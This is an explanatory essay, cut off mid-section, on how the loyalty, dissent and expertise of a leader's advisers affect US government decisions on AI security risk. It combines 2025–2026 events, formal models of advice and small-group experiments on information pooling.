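# How a Leader's Advisers Affect Government Decisions on AI Security Risk

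## What an advisory circle is and how to judge a decision

On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on testing advanced AI models, hours before the ceremony (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). David Sacks, who no longer held his White House post as adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning to argue against the order, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

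An advisory circle is the people whose counsel reaches a leader before a decision, whether or not they hold office, so Sacks belonged to one that morning. Political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades whether decisions get better or worse when the circle includes people who disagree, and what happens when a leader picks or keeps members for their loyalty. Most of that work concerns wars and diplomatic crises, but the same questions now arise over AI security risk, the chance that AI systems cause serious harm to a country through misuse, theft, military use or loss of human control. The popular view that dissent helps and loyalty hurts may be right on average but wrong in many cases, and testing it requires defining its terms first.

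### The decisions and who takes them

Four kinds of decision are at issue.

- Testing before release: whether developers must, or may, let the government examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before the public can use it. The order that Trump eventually signed in June 2026 asks companies for up to 30 days, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and officials gain no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).
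- Export controls: which foreign buyers may have the chips that train and run AI, and whether a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, may go abroad.
- Military use: which tasks the armed forces and intelligence agencies hand to AI, and how much human judgement remains before anyone uses force.
- Emergency action against a model: what the government does when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. In May 2026 Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that the United States had no orderly process for this.

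These decisions put different demands on an advisory circle. A president can rewrite a testing rule in two weeks but cannot recover chips that have already been exported. In an emergency, the president may have only hours to decide, which leaves little time to find the one official who understands the model.

In the United States, all four fall mainly to the president and to officials who serve at the president's pleasure. Congress could write binding rules, but in September 2026 some House Democrats were still asking the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The Commerce Department administers most export controls and runs the centre that tests frontier models under agreements with their developers (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). The Defense Department decides most questions of military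 use, within any limits the president and the law set.

A national security council exists so that these departments can discuss policy together. Under the U.S. Code, the American council advises the president on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together. Trump set out how it now works in a memorandum on his first day back in office, the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). Its members include the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence, treasury and energy, the attorney general and the chief of staff. The commerce secretary, whose department tests the models, and the science adviser are not on the list, but the national security adviser can invite them. That discretion is a large part of the adviser's job, which also includes setting the agenda and making sure someone records what the president decided.

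The memorandum also sets out how disagreements reach the president. Cabinet members first meet without the president in a Principals Committee. If they fail to agree, any voting member can formally object and send the matter to the full council, which the president chairs. The director of national intelligence attends without a vote and so cannot force a referral alone. This has become somewhat important for AI because in October 2026 Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a federal AI task force whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

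A chief of staff runs the leader's office and so has a great deal of control over which people and papers reach the leader. The American chief of staff also gives the final ruling when an official disputes the minutes of a Principals Committee meeting. In practice the power goes further. Curlee (2026) recounts in *The Purge* that the council's directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart meetings between departments early in 2025. The chief of staff suspended the meetings, which could not resume without the personal approval of Stephen Miller, then homeland security adviser. Curlee ran the council's intelligence programmes until the White House removed her that April, so she was close to the events but is hardly a neutral source. Miller himself became chief of staff in November 2026, according to the White House (2026).

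The science adviser normally heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976. The adviser tells the president what is technically possible, what is uncertain and which claims from agencies or companies are credible. The office doesn't command troops or license products, so the adviser's influence depends on whether the president wants to listen.

### Five properties of a circle

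When critics say that a leader listens only to yes-men, they may mean that the advisers hold a narrow range of views, that they are too loyal, that they lack expertise, that the wrong people have access, or that nobody is protected from dismissal. A circle can have one of these problems without the others, but people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Range of views is how widely members' positions differ on the matter at hand. A cabinet can be bitterly divided over tariffs yet agree unanimously that testing AI models is a waste of time. It is fairly common for advisers to argue openly in front of a president. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, assembled records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They had 270 of the records read closely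 for dissent and found some form of debate in 64 per cent of those meetings.

*Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024) defines loyalty as an adviser's reluctance to publicly criticise a decision he or she opposes, and gives cases in which loyalty did not match agreement with the leader's views. Robert McNamara, John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, was a registered Republican who favoured intervention more than Democrats were expected to, yet he was fiercely loyal to two Democratic presidents. Chester Bowles, a liberal like Kennedy, argued inside the government against the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. When it failed, he leaked his memorandum opposing it and later lost his job. A leader in Kennedy's position would usually have found more agreement with Bowles, but McNamara was the wiser choice for one who wanted discretion.

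Expertise is knowledge that bears on the decision, including knowledge of how to carry it out. Curlee estimates that a council director needs 12 to 18 months on the job to learn, for instance, how the Treasury writes sanctions that survive in court. How much an adviser's experience counts may also depend on the leader's own experience, as Saunders (2017) argues in *No Substitute for Experience*. This is a problem for AI decisions because few heads of government can tell a good safety evaluation from a bad one, and a confident amateur may sound to them much like a careful specialist.

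Advisers have access when their counsel arrives in time to affect the decision. High rank does not guarantee it. Jost and colleagues cite the case of Vice President Hubert Humphrey, whom Lyndon Johnson shut out of deliberations on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. Sacks, by contrast, had no office in 2026 but had access by telephone. Whole departments can lose access too. Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* describes how Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate their army's move across the line of control in Kashmir, but the government's institutions kept that knowledge from being passed on.

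Protection from dismissal is the last, and it may do little on its own. President Johnson could not fire Humphrey, his vice president, but he could sideline him anyway. Most other American advisers lack even this protection. By Curlee's account, an outside activist brought President Trump a list of supposed enemies in April 2025, and the people who then lost their posts included council directors whom his own administration had appointed, even though they were conservative Republicans with decades of experience.

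Some advisers stay silent to save their influence for a later issue, rather than out of fear of being fired. James Thomson, a former council staff member whom Malis quotes, described officials who do this "to live to fight another day". A guaranteed term of office would do little for them, because they fear that the leader will stop listening to them.

### Loyal to what?

Malis's definition covers conduct, not motive. An adviser may be loyal to a person, a policy or an office, and outsiders can't tell which as long as the leader keeps the same policy and stays within the law.

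McNamara comes close to pure loyalty to a person. He labelled his memoranda "draft recommendations" and revised them afterwards to match what the president had decided, so that historians would find no difference between his advice and the decision. This kept the administration united, but it falsified the record that people would later need to judge the advice. Bowles was loyal to a policy, and allies on the party's liberal wing counted on him to tell them when the administration strayed. Loyalty to an office means doing what the post requires, whoever that helps. At a Senate hearing in December 2006, a senator asked Robert Gates, George W. Bush's nominee for defence secretary, whether the United States was winning in Iraq. Gates answered "No, sir", two months after Bush had insisted that it was.

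When a leader reverses a policy, it becomes clearer whether an adviser is loyal to the policy or to the leader. When Trump decided to pull American troops out of the coalition fighting in Syria, Defence Secretary James Mattis argued against it, lost and resigned, writing that the president had a right to a secretary "whose views are better aligned with yours". Mattis put a policy, respect for allies, above loyalty to Trump, but he accepted that the elected president was entitled to decide. William Perry had disagreed just as seriously with Bill Clinton over how fast to enlarge NATO. He considered resigning but stayed because Clinton had given him a full hearing.

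Leaders have good reason to want some of this. Voters elected the president, so an official who quietly obstructs a lawful decision is overruling them. Problems arise when a leader mistakes an official's loyalty to the office for personal disloyalty. Curlee thinks this happened after 2019, when whistleblowing by career officials on the council's staff led to Trump's first impeachment. The president and his political staff came to regard such officials as potential adversaries.

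### Process and outcome

Process quality is how well the decision-makers examined the options, evidence and objections, regardless of how events turned out. Suppose government testers estimate a one-in-twenty chance that a new model will help attackers in a way its safeguards miss. The leader hears the testers argue for delay and the Treasury reply that banks need the model now to find security flaws in their own software. After questioning both sides closely, the leader allows the release with extra monitoring. Attackers then use the model in a way the safeguards miss and shut down a hospital network. The outcome is terrible, but nothing here shows that the leader decided badly. If the leader allowed twenty such releases and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such disaster would be nearly two in three.

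A good outcome also doesn't show that a decision was made well. In April 2011 Barack Obama had to choose between a raid, an air strike and waiting, on uncertain intelligence that Osama bin Laden might be in a compound in Pakistan, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts. If the compound had been empty, the quality of the deliberation would have been the same. Curlee argues that the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 worked, but that its success helped to hide the lack of any plan for what came next.

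The process behind a decision should be judged by a standard that does not depend on hindsight, and the White House memorandum contains a usable one. The council's staff must gather the relevant facts, consider "a full range of views and options", assess the risks and costs of each, and accurately report disagreements among senior officials to the president. Someone with access to the papers could check most of this on the day of the decision.

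Applying the test as a checklist would miss a lot. Leaders sometimes include a tame dissenter to make a settled decision look debated. It is also not enough for a warning to reach the leader. According to Curlee, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Trump before the February 2026 attack on Iran that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, and the administration went ahead without clear plans for a closure. Curlee wrote after the war had gone badly, so hindsight may have influenced the criticism, but this part of it rests on a warning given before the attack. Deliberation also takes time. Critics called Joe Biden's council slow and cumbersome, and in an AI emergency a thorough review may be worse than a rough one finished days earlier.

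### Why cause is hard to show

Leaders choose their advisers. A president who already wants light regulation of AI will tend to appoint people who want it too, and will then regulate lightly. An observer who sees only the appointments and the policy may credit the advisers with a decision the president would have made alone. Observers can also overestimate the value of dissent, because a leader who tolerates critics is probably curious and patient in other ways, and those habits, rather than the critics, may lead to better decisions.

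Appointments also vary with the leader's party and the timing of elections. Malis compared defence and foreign ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021 and found that leaders of dovish parties were more than twice as likely as leaders of hawkish ones to appoint people from outside their own party. Such appointments grew rarer as re-election approached. Party and election timing also affect a leader's policies directly, so a simple comparison of mixed and uniform circles would not isolate the advisers' effect.

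Researchers can partly separate advisers' influence from a president's own leanings. Jost and colleagues tested whether hawkish advisers push presidents towards conflict by comparing meetings under the same president, which holds that president's fixed leanings constant. They adjusted for the topic under discussion in case presidents invited hawks to meetings where they already meant to be tough. They also compared the people presidents appointed to senior posts with the candidates they had considered and passed over. The appointees were not systematically closer to the president in hawkishness, which weakens the suspicion that presidents simply hire people who share their views. The data cover only eight presidents, however, so the suspicion remains. A president's mood in a given week can also still affect both the guest list and the decision.

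Failures attract more study than successes. Much of the best-known writing on advisers, including the work behind the term groupthink, started from disasters. If unanimous advice preceded 16 of 20 failures and 160 of 200 successes, the rate would be 80 per cent in both groups, but a study of the failures alone could make unanimity look harmful. Jost and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by coding every substantive decision in their records, 950 of them towards adversaries, instead of only the major uses of force.

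AI decisions are also too recent to judge by their results. Nobody can yet say what a 30-day voluntary review has prevented or what harm it has done, and a year without a catastrophe is equally consistent with a good policy, a useless one and luck. Most of the records that would show who told the president what will stay closed for years. For now, people can judge only the process behind these decisions, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' sources.

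The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of source. Formal theory can show what follows if leaders and advisers have certain aims, but not whether real ones have them. Experiments can establish cause because they assign dissenters at random, though the participants are volunteers with little at stake. Comparisons of many government decisions test whether a pattern holds in actual cabinets, subject to the selection problems described above. Historians can use archives on nuclear weapons and missile defence to trace a piece of advice from memorandum to decision, one case at a time. Studies of autocracies show what happens when loyalty counts most. Official inquiries can compel testimony but usually begin because something went wrong. Reporting from 2025 and 2026 is the only evidence about the AI decisions themselves, and much of it relies on unnamed people with an interest in the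 story. Simulated crises can put the same kind of group through an AI emergency repeatedly, although the players know that nobody will be hurt.

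## What formal theory predicts about loyal and dissenting advisers

The simplest argument for consulting several people is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer, and a group of equally able advisers are each more likely than not to find it, independently of one another. A majority of them is then more reliable than any one adviser. If each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of five is right about 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of eleven about 92 per cent. The majority does better because, in a group of five, the others outvote one or two advisers who are wrong.

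If three of the five advisers repeat whatever the leader thinks, they form a majority, so the majority is right only as often as the leader is. If he is right 60 per cent of the time, following the majority is worse than asking either of the other two advisers alone. One such adviser would do little harm, leaving the majority right 81 per cent of the time, while two would lower that to 72 per cent. The leader is also likely to be far too confident. If he mistook the three for independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, their agreement would seem to make his view 95 per cent likely to be right, when the true figure is still 60 per cent.

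None of this favours dissent for its own sake, because an adviser who always opposes the leader gives as little information as one who always agrees. If each adviser is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time, so adding advisers makes the majority less accurate.

The theorem fits decisions about frontier models poorly for two reasons. First, departments that all rely on the same developer's safety tests will share any error in those tests, even if they disagree about policy. A panel of AI advisers built on one model would have the same weakness. Second, a majority vote gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one. The leader should then delay whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 9 per cent. Starting from even odds, a three-to-two vote for "safe" among the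 70 per cent advisers leaves a 30 per cent chance of danger, so the leader should overrule the majority. At four to one the chance falls to 7 per cent and release is reasonable, so the leader needs to know the vote count as well as which side won.

### Why advisers echo the leader

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why workers who are neither cowardly nor stupid can still echo their boss's opinion. A firm wants a worker to put effort into investigating a question, but the boss cannot objectively check the answer. He judges it against his own impression, so a worker who wants a good review tries to guess that impression.

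When an adviser is rewarded for agreeing with the leader, his honesty depends largely on how well he can guess the leader's opinion. Suppose the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and the leader's private impression is right 60 per cent of the time. If the adviser has no idea what the leader thinks, he does best to report honestly, because an honest report matches the leader's impression 54 per cent of the time and a false one 46 per cent. Once he learns the leader's opinion, he can match it every time by repeating it, and has no reason to do any research.

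A larger reward for good reviews therefore leads workers to put in more effort but also to flatter more. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that the urge to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. The second conclusion makes sense because a boss who learns little from his subordinates has less reason to let them make decisions.

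Economists disagree about whether the trade-off is inescapable. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to exert effort and to tell the truth. But presidents reward cabinet members with access and promotion at their own discretion, not under performance contracts, so their situation is close to Prendergast's original problem. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues from a free-market standpoint that the real problem is in government, because a firm full of yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government department does not. Elections punish bad government, but slowly, and voters judge hundreds of decisions at once.

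The obvious remedy is for leaders to withhold their opinions until their advisers have given theirs, but this is hard for a president who has campaigned on the issue.

Advisers may also deceive themselves instead of the leader. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models collective denial, which overlaps with what the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink, a close group's drive for agreement that overrides its appraisal of alternatives. In the model, people dislike expecting bad outcomes, so they sometimes ignore or forget bad news. Denial spreads when one person's denial harms the others. If an adviser's colleagues ignore a danger, the adviser's own prospects get worse, so the truth becomes more painful and more tempting to ignore. A leader who promised never to punish bad news would still not hear it, because the advisers are not hiding it to please the leader but ignoring it themselves.

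### The case for advisers who share the leader's aims

A leader who wants honest information often does best with advisers who share his goals. The classic argument comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Crawford and Sobel. They found that when an adviser knows something the leader can't check, and would like a somewhat different decision, the adviser can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

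The standard formal model of advice can be illustrated with a new AI system whose danger is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The leader wants safeguards to match the danger exactly, while a security official wants them ten points stricter. If the leader took the official's figures at face value, the official would add ten to each of them, and the leader, knowing this, would stop believing them. The most the official can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 30. The leader then sets safeguards at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 65 or 15. When the danger is exactly 30, the official would like safeguards at 40, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to lie about whether the danger is above or below 30. An official who wants safeguards only two points stricter can credibly report which of five ranges the danger falls in, while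 one who wants them 25 points stricter can convey nothing.

Crawford and Sobel also show that, if the leader and adviser settle on the most informative way of communicating available, the leader is better off the closer their preferences are. This supports choosing advisers with similar aims, which is different from choosing them for personal loyalty. An adviser like McNamara, who will never embarrass the president in public, may still shade what he reports in private if he wants a different policy.

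Adding a second adviser can make the first less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a loyal aide, a better-informed expert with different aims, or both. In a simplified version, everyone's information is equally good and the expert wants policy 11 points higher than the leader does. If the leader consults only the expert, a false alarm would raise the policy by 25 points. That would overshoot the expert's ideal by 14 points, while honesty leaves the policy 11 points short of it, so he tells the truth. If the leader also consults a second, honest adviser, she gives each report less weight, and a false alarm raises the policy by only 20 points. The expert then lies, because overshooting his ideal by 9 points is better for him than falling 11 short.

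When the expert's aims are close to the leader's, the leader should consult both the expert and the loyal aide. As their aims diverge, the leader should drop the aide to keep the expert honest. If they diverge further, the expert is not worth consulting even alone, and the leader should return to the aide. Much the same happens when the aide's weakness is that he tends to repeat the leader's own information. Migrow and colleagues apply this to changes of government: a new president whose views are far from the last one's may be right to dismiss very able career officials. Conversely, a president who discovers that the inherited experts' views are closer to his than he feared can safely bring in loyal but inexperienced people alongside them.

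Even an adviser who agrees with the leader about almost everything may not give candid advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who ranks a set of projects as the leader does, but gives no weight to what the leader would gain by rejecting them all. The adviser therefore recommends a project that looks good enough to be accepted, even when both would be better off with another. An official who believes mandatory testing is best, but expects the president to refuse it and do nothing, may recommend a voluntary scheme and never mention mandatory testing.

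All of this assumes that the adviser already has the relevant information, but someone has to gather it. According to Migrow and colleagues, earlier work by Che and Kartik found that an adviser whose opinion differs from the leader's may work harder to find and disclose evidence, because he expects it to change the leader's mind.

These arguments apply more to AI questions when the leader can't check what advisers tell him. A tester can show a president's staff a model breaking into a practice network, so the tester's preferences hardly matter. But nobody can demonstrate how likely a future model is to escape human control, or how soon a rival country will catch up, so the leader mostly has to rely on the adviser's word.

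### When a biased adviser is worth more than a neutral one

Bias does less harm when the leader knows about it. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, asked what a rational leader learns from an adviser who leans one way. The leader learns more when such an adviser recommends against his usual position than when he repeats it. Suppose a hawk urges action in 95 per cent of the cases where action is right and in 70 per cent of those where it is wrong. If the leader starts from even odds, hearing "act" raises the chance that action is right only to about 58 per cent (95/(95 + 70)), while hearing "do not act" raises the chance that action is wrong to about 86 per cent (30/(30 + 5)).

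A neutral adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time would still serve an undecided leader better, but the hawk is more useful to a leader who already leans towards action. Suppose the leader thinks action is 75 per cent likely to be right. If the neutral adviser says "do not act", that estimate falls to 56 per cent and the leader acts anyway, so the neutral adviser never changes the decision. If the hawk says "do not act", the estimate falls to 33 per cent and the leader does not act. By following the hawk, the leader decides correctly about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent by always acting.

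A dove with the opposite bias would be no use to this leader, because he objects so often that his objection leaves the chance at 69 per cent. Calvert concluded that under reasonable conditions a rational leader should seek advice that leans his own way, a habit that psychologists usually treat as a failing. The result does not depend on biased advice being easier to get or more pleasant to hear.

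*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy, where leaders answer for their mistakes and so have particular reason to value a warning from an unexpected source. The argument also applies to a phone call like the one Sacks made in May 2026. If Trump already knew that Sacks opposed such orders, he learned little from the mere fact that Sacks opposed this one, and would have learned far more if Sacks had supported it. But Sacks may have offered new facts or arguments, which Calvert's yes-or-no signals leave out.

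This is probably the best theoretical case for an advisory circle of like-minded people, but it has a demanding condition, which is that the hawk must object in nearly a third of the cases where action is wrong. A hawk who has learned that objections end careers will urge action every time, so his advice gives the leader no information. Calvert's argument therefore supports appointing people who share the leader's leanings and protecting them when they disagree.

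### Rulers who fear able aides

Unlike the leader considered so far, who is secure in office, a ruler who might lose power to a conspiracy must choose between capable subordinates who might defect and less capable ones who will not. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, formally models this loyalty–competence trade-off. A co-author's column in The Moscow Times, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), summarises the main argument that competent candidates tend to recognise a leader's weaknesses and change sides. The column also calls the paper a "toy model", good for showing roughly how something works but often impractical for precise forecasts.

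*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a later version of the mechanism. A dictator is vulnerable in some periods and safe in others but can't tell which. A cautious policy guarantees his survival but lowers his payoff, while a risky policy avoids that loss but brings him down if he is vulnerable. He hires an aide who receives a warning signal, and the aide's competence is the probability that the signal is correct. Some aides secretly sympathise with the opposition, and any aide can falsely report that all is well. If the dictator survives, he discovers the lie and the aide forfeits his pay.

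Suppose the dictator is vulnerable one period in five. If an aide whose signals are 95 per cent accurate gets a signal that the dictator is vulnerable, he is 83 per cent sure that a lie would topple the dictator. An aide whose signals are 60 per cent accurate would be only 27 per cent sure. The less accurate aide stays loyal because he can't tell when betrayal would work.

A dictator choosing aides weighs better information against the risk of treason. In the 2026 model, repressing the opposition makes a challenge less likely but defeat more dangerous, because the next ruler has more reason to kill a predecessor known for repression. With more to lose, the dictator picks less able aides out of fear and makes worse decisions, even on matters where nobody could betray him. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble" and offer the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. They concede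 that such models leave out most of the people involved, and the historical cases illustrate the mechanism without testing it.

The preference for weak aides reverses under several conditions. A ruler with little fear of losing office can safely take on able advisers. Egorov and Sonin note that Francisco Franco's technocratic reforms of 1957 to 1959 in Spain followed a drastic fall in repression. In a model by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, listed in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent rulers are also more willing to recruit competent agents. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* cites Kemal Atatürk, who relied for most of his presidency on the very able İsmet İnönü. Its example of a ruler too bumbling to trust that he could win a contest for power is Idi Amin, who had no regular right-hand man. A common enemy can also make able people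 safe to employ. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) argues that rulers distrust competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to prevent one. A radical movement that threatens the whole elite removes that reason for distrust.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) focuses on what a subordinate could do next. In the model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. If the ruler falls, an unemployed subordinate may find work under the successor. Less competent subordinates are more loyal, which fits the intuition that they have poorer prospects elsewhere. Dictators who care about economic performance therefore hire more competent subordinates and lose power sooner, while patient dictators, who care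 more about future years in office, hire incompetent ones more often.

Elected leaders face a milder form of this trade-off, because a president does not expect his science adviser to overthrow him and the constitution limits how long he can stay anyway. But an adviser's outside options still matter. Someone who understands frontier models well enough to advise a president could usually earn much more at a company that builds them, which makes it easier to resign over a disagreement. A president who wants advisers who can't afford to leave will therefore tend to get people who know less. An adviser who hopes to work for a developer next year may also avoid offending it now.

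### Models in which opposition helps

Suppose nobody can observe how hard officials looked for evidence, so the leader can reward them only according to what he decides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole 1999) shows why he may then do better to hire two partisans than one impartial investigator. For example, he may be deciding whether to tighten, loosen or keep a rule on chip exports. One search may find evidence for tightening and another may find evidence for loosening, and each succeeds half the time. The leader changes the rule in the direction of the evidence if only one search succeeds, and keeps it as it is if both succeed or both fail.

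An impartial official who searches for evidence on one side of a question has a 50 per cent chance of changing the rule. If he searches on both sides, the chance is still 50 per cent, because his two findings may cancel out. A bonus for changing the rule therefore gives him no reason to make the second search, and a bonus for leaving it alone would reward him for doing nothing. Two advocates, one for each side, avoid the problem if each is rewarded when the decision goes his way. That happens a quarter of the time if both search, and never for an advocate who doesn't search. Each therefore searches, and the leader sees whatever evidence either of them finds and chooses to show.

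The advocates need not be honest or believe in their side. They can hide evidence that hurts their case, but each has reason to find what the other is hiding. The theory assumes that they can't forge evidence. This is reasonable for a test result that anyone can reproduce, but much less so for forecasts and classified intelligence, where an official can exaggerate with little risk of exposure. The two sides also need comparable resources, which a developer with hundreds of researchers and a government office with a few dozen would not have.

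*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), by Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar, gives a different reason for wanting disagreement. In its model, one person chooses a project, another carries it out, and both have favourites. The implementer works harder on a project he expects to succeed. If he shares the chooser's tastes, the chooser can indulge them and still get good work. If he doesn't, the chooser must pick projects that the evidence supports, or they will fail for lack of effort. This happens even if the implementer never voices his disagreement. His presence also makes the decision more convincing, because a leader who goes against his staff's preferences probably has good information. Dissent is most useful when uncertainty is high and information matters a lot, as in most decisions about frontier models.

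Malis adds the public as an audience. In his model of a foreign crisis, an independent appointee may criticise the leader openly if he ignores her advice, and that threat gives her private advice more weight. It also helps voters to discipline a leader whose views are more extreme than theirs. But any appointment that improves deterrence, the accuracy of advice or the leader's popularity worsens at least one of the other two. An independent appointee can strengthen deterrence under a dovish leader, because fear of exposure makes him more willing to use force, but weakens it under a hawkish leader, whom the same fear makes less willing. In an AI crisis, having an independent appointee might make a leader more likely to shut down a dangerous model or to keep a popular one running, depending on what voters want.

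### What dissent costs

Delay is the easiest drawback to quantify. Suppose, using the jury theorem's figures, that a leader can decide now on the word of one adviser, who is right 70 per cent of the time, or wait two days for all five and be right 84 per cent of the time. Waiting is worthwhile only if the right decision keeps at least 83 per cent of its value (70 divided by 84). For a rule on chip exports, a two-day delay would lose almost none of that value. If attackers are using a model to break into hospitals, the delay might lose half of it, and the leader should act on the single opinion.

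Leaks are harder to separate from the benefits. Malis's independent appointee gets some of her influence from the threat of going public, so a leader who removes the threat also loses that influence. Leaders who fear leaks can tell fewer people about the decision, but this leaves likely dissenters with less information and makes their objections easier to dismiss. Publicity can also cause the harm the government was trying to prevent, for example when it reveals a newly found flaw in widely used software.

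Landier and his co-authors model weak execution directly. An official who disagrees with a decision works less hard to carry it out, even when the project is sound, so an organisation can have too much dissent as well as too little. They attribute this to lower motivation, not sabotage. The harm is greatest when the dissenters are the people who must do the work, such as engineers who would have to move a military system to a different AI model at short notice. An adviser who has no part in carrying out the decision can object without causing this harm.

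### Decisions without feedback

Several of these models depend on the leader knowing things about his advisers that he could normally learn only from results. Calvert's leader knows that the hawk urges action in 70 per cent of the cases where action is wrong. If nobody ever finds out which cases those were, the leader sees only that the hawk says "act" 82.5 per cent of the time. A perfectly accurate adviser would say "act" just as often if action were right in 82.5 per cent of cases. The leader can't infer much from an adviser's party or career either, since someone who fears China may want strict export controls or the fastest possible release of American models.

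Late feedback also makes Prendergast's problem worse. A boss who will learn the truth next month can judge the advice against it, but a president deciding whether a safety test was adequate may leave office before anyone knows. That leaves him only his own impression to judge the advice by, and judging advice that way produces yes-men. The jury theorem is similarly hard to apply. Its arithmetic is correct for advisers who are right 70 per cent of the time, but no expert on loss of control has a record long enough to show whether they are right 70 per cent of the time or 40.

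Dewatripont and Tirole's design is least affected by long delays before outcomes are known, because it rewards advocates according to the decision itself. The leader still has to recognise good evidence when an advocate presents it, so most heads of government need at least one person whose technical judgement they trust, even when advocates argue opposing sides.

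## Experiments on dissent in small groups

The jury theorem assumes that advisers make their mistakes independently. In practice, several advisers may have read the same briefing, while each also knows something the others don't. Psychologists reproduce this situation with a task called a hidden profile, in which group members can identify the best option only by pooling the facts that each of them alone knows.

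Suppose three advisers must recommend whether to release a frontier model now or delay it. Eleven equally important facts bear on the choice, four for release and seven for delay. All three advisers know the four facts for release and one of the facts for delay. Each also knows two facts for delay that the others don't: one has seen two bad test results, another has read two reports of attempted theft, and the third knows of two banks that aren't ready. Each adviser therefore knows four facts for release and three for delay, and prefers release, even though the eleven facts together favor delay.

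A leader who polled them would get three votes for release, and would be far too confident if she treated those votes as independent judgements.

Discussion does not reliably fix this, because a fact that all three advisers know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one of them knows. If each adviser has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact he knows, a fact known to all three has a 66 per cent chance of coming up. On average the meeting then hears 2.6 facts for release and 2.5 for delay, so the large lead for delay disappears. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which tilts the discussion further towards release.

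In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read everything, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A. When each member read only two of A's good points, different for each member, 18 per cent of 38 groups chose A, although the instructions had warned members that others in their group might have different information.

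Discussion made the error more common in some groups. Where each of the four members had facts that favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. The seven groups that correctly chose A all included at least two people who had favoured A before the discussion.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of such tasks. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the facts. Inviting more people does not reliably help, because larger groups tend to talk for longer but spend a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knows.

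*Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments that tried to reduce the dominance of shared facts. Requiring groups to collect all the facts before anyone stated a preference did not reduce it, and neither did making groups answer for their decision. Telling members where to look for the facts they lacked did help.

### Groups that start out divided

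Stasser and Titus suspected that disagreement would make people share more of what they knew, so in some groups they gave two members facts favouring B and two members facts favouring C. These groups correctly chose A 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for groups steered towards B alone. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but it gave no evidence that dissent helped.

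Twenty years later, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reported a similar experiment with a better design. Students in Munich acted as a committee hiring an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad, but the sheet each student read made the other three look better. The experimenters asked each student privately for a preference, took the sheets away, and used the answers to form groups of three. This let them control who disagreed with whom, which Stasser and Titus had only influenced indirectly. The results cover 135 groups.

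| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate, the third another | 28% |
| All three preferred different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, the third the best one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates, the third the best one | 59% |

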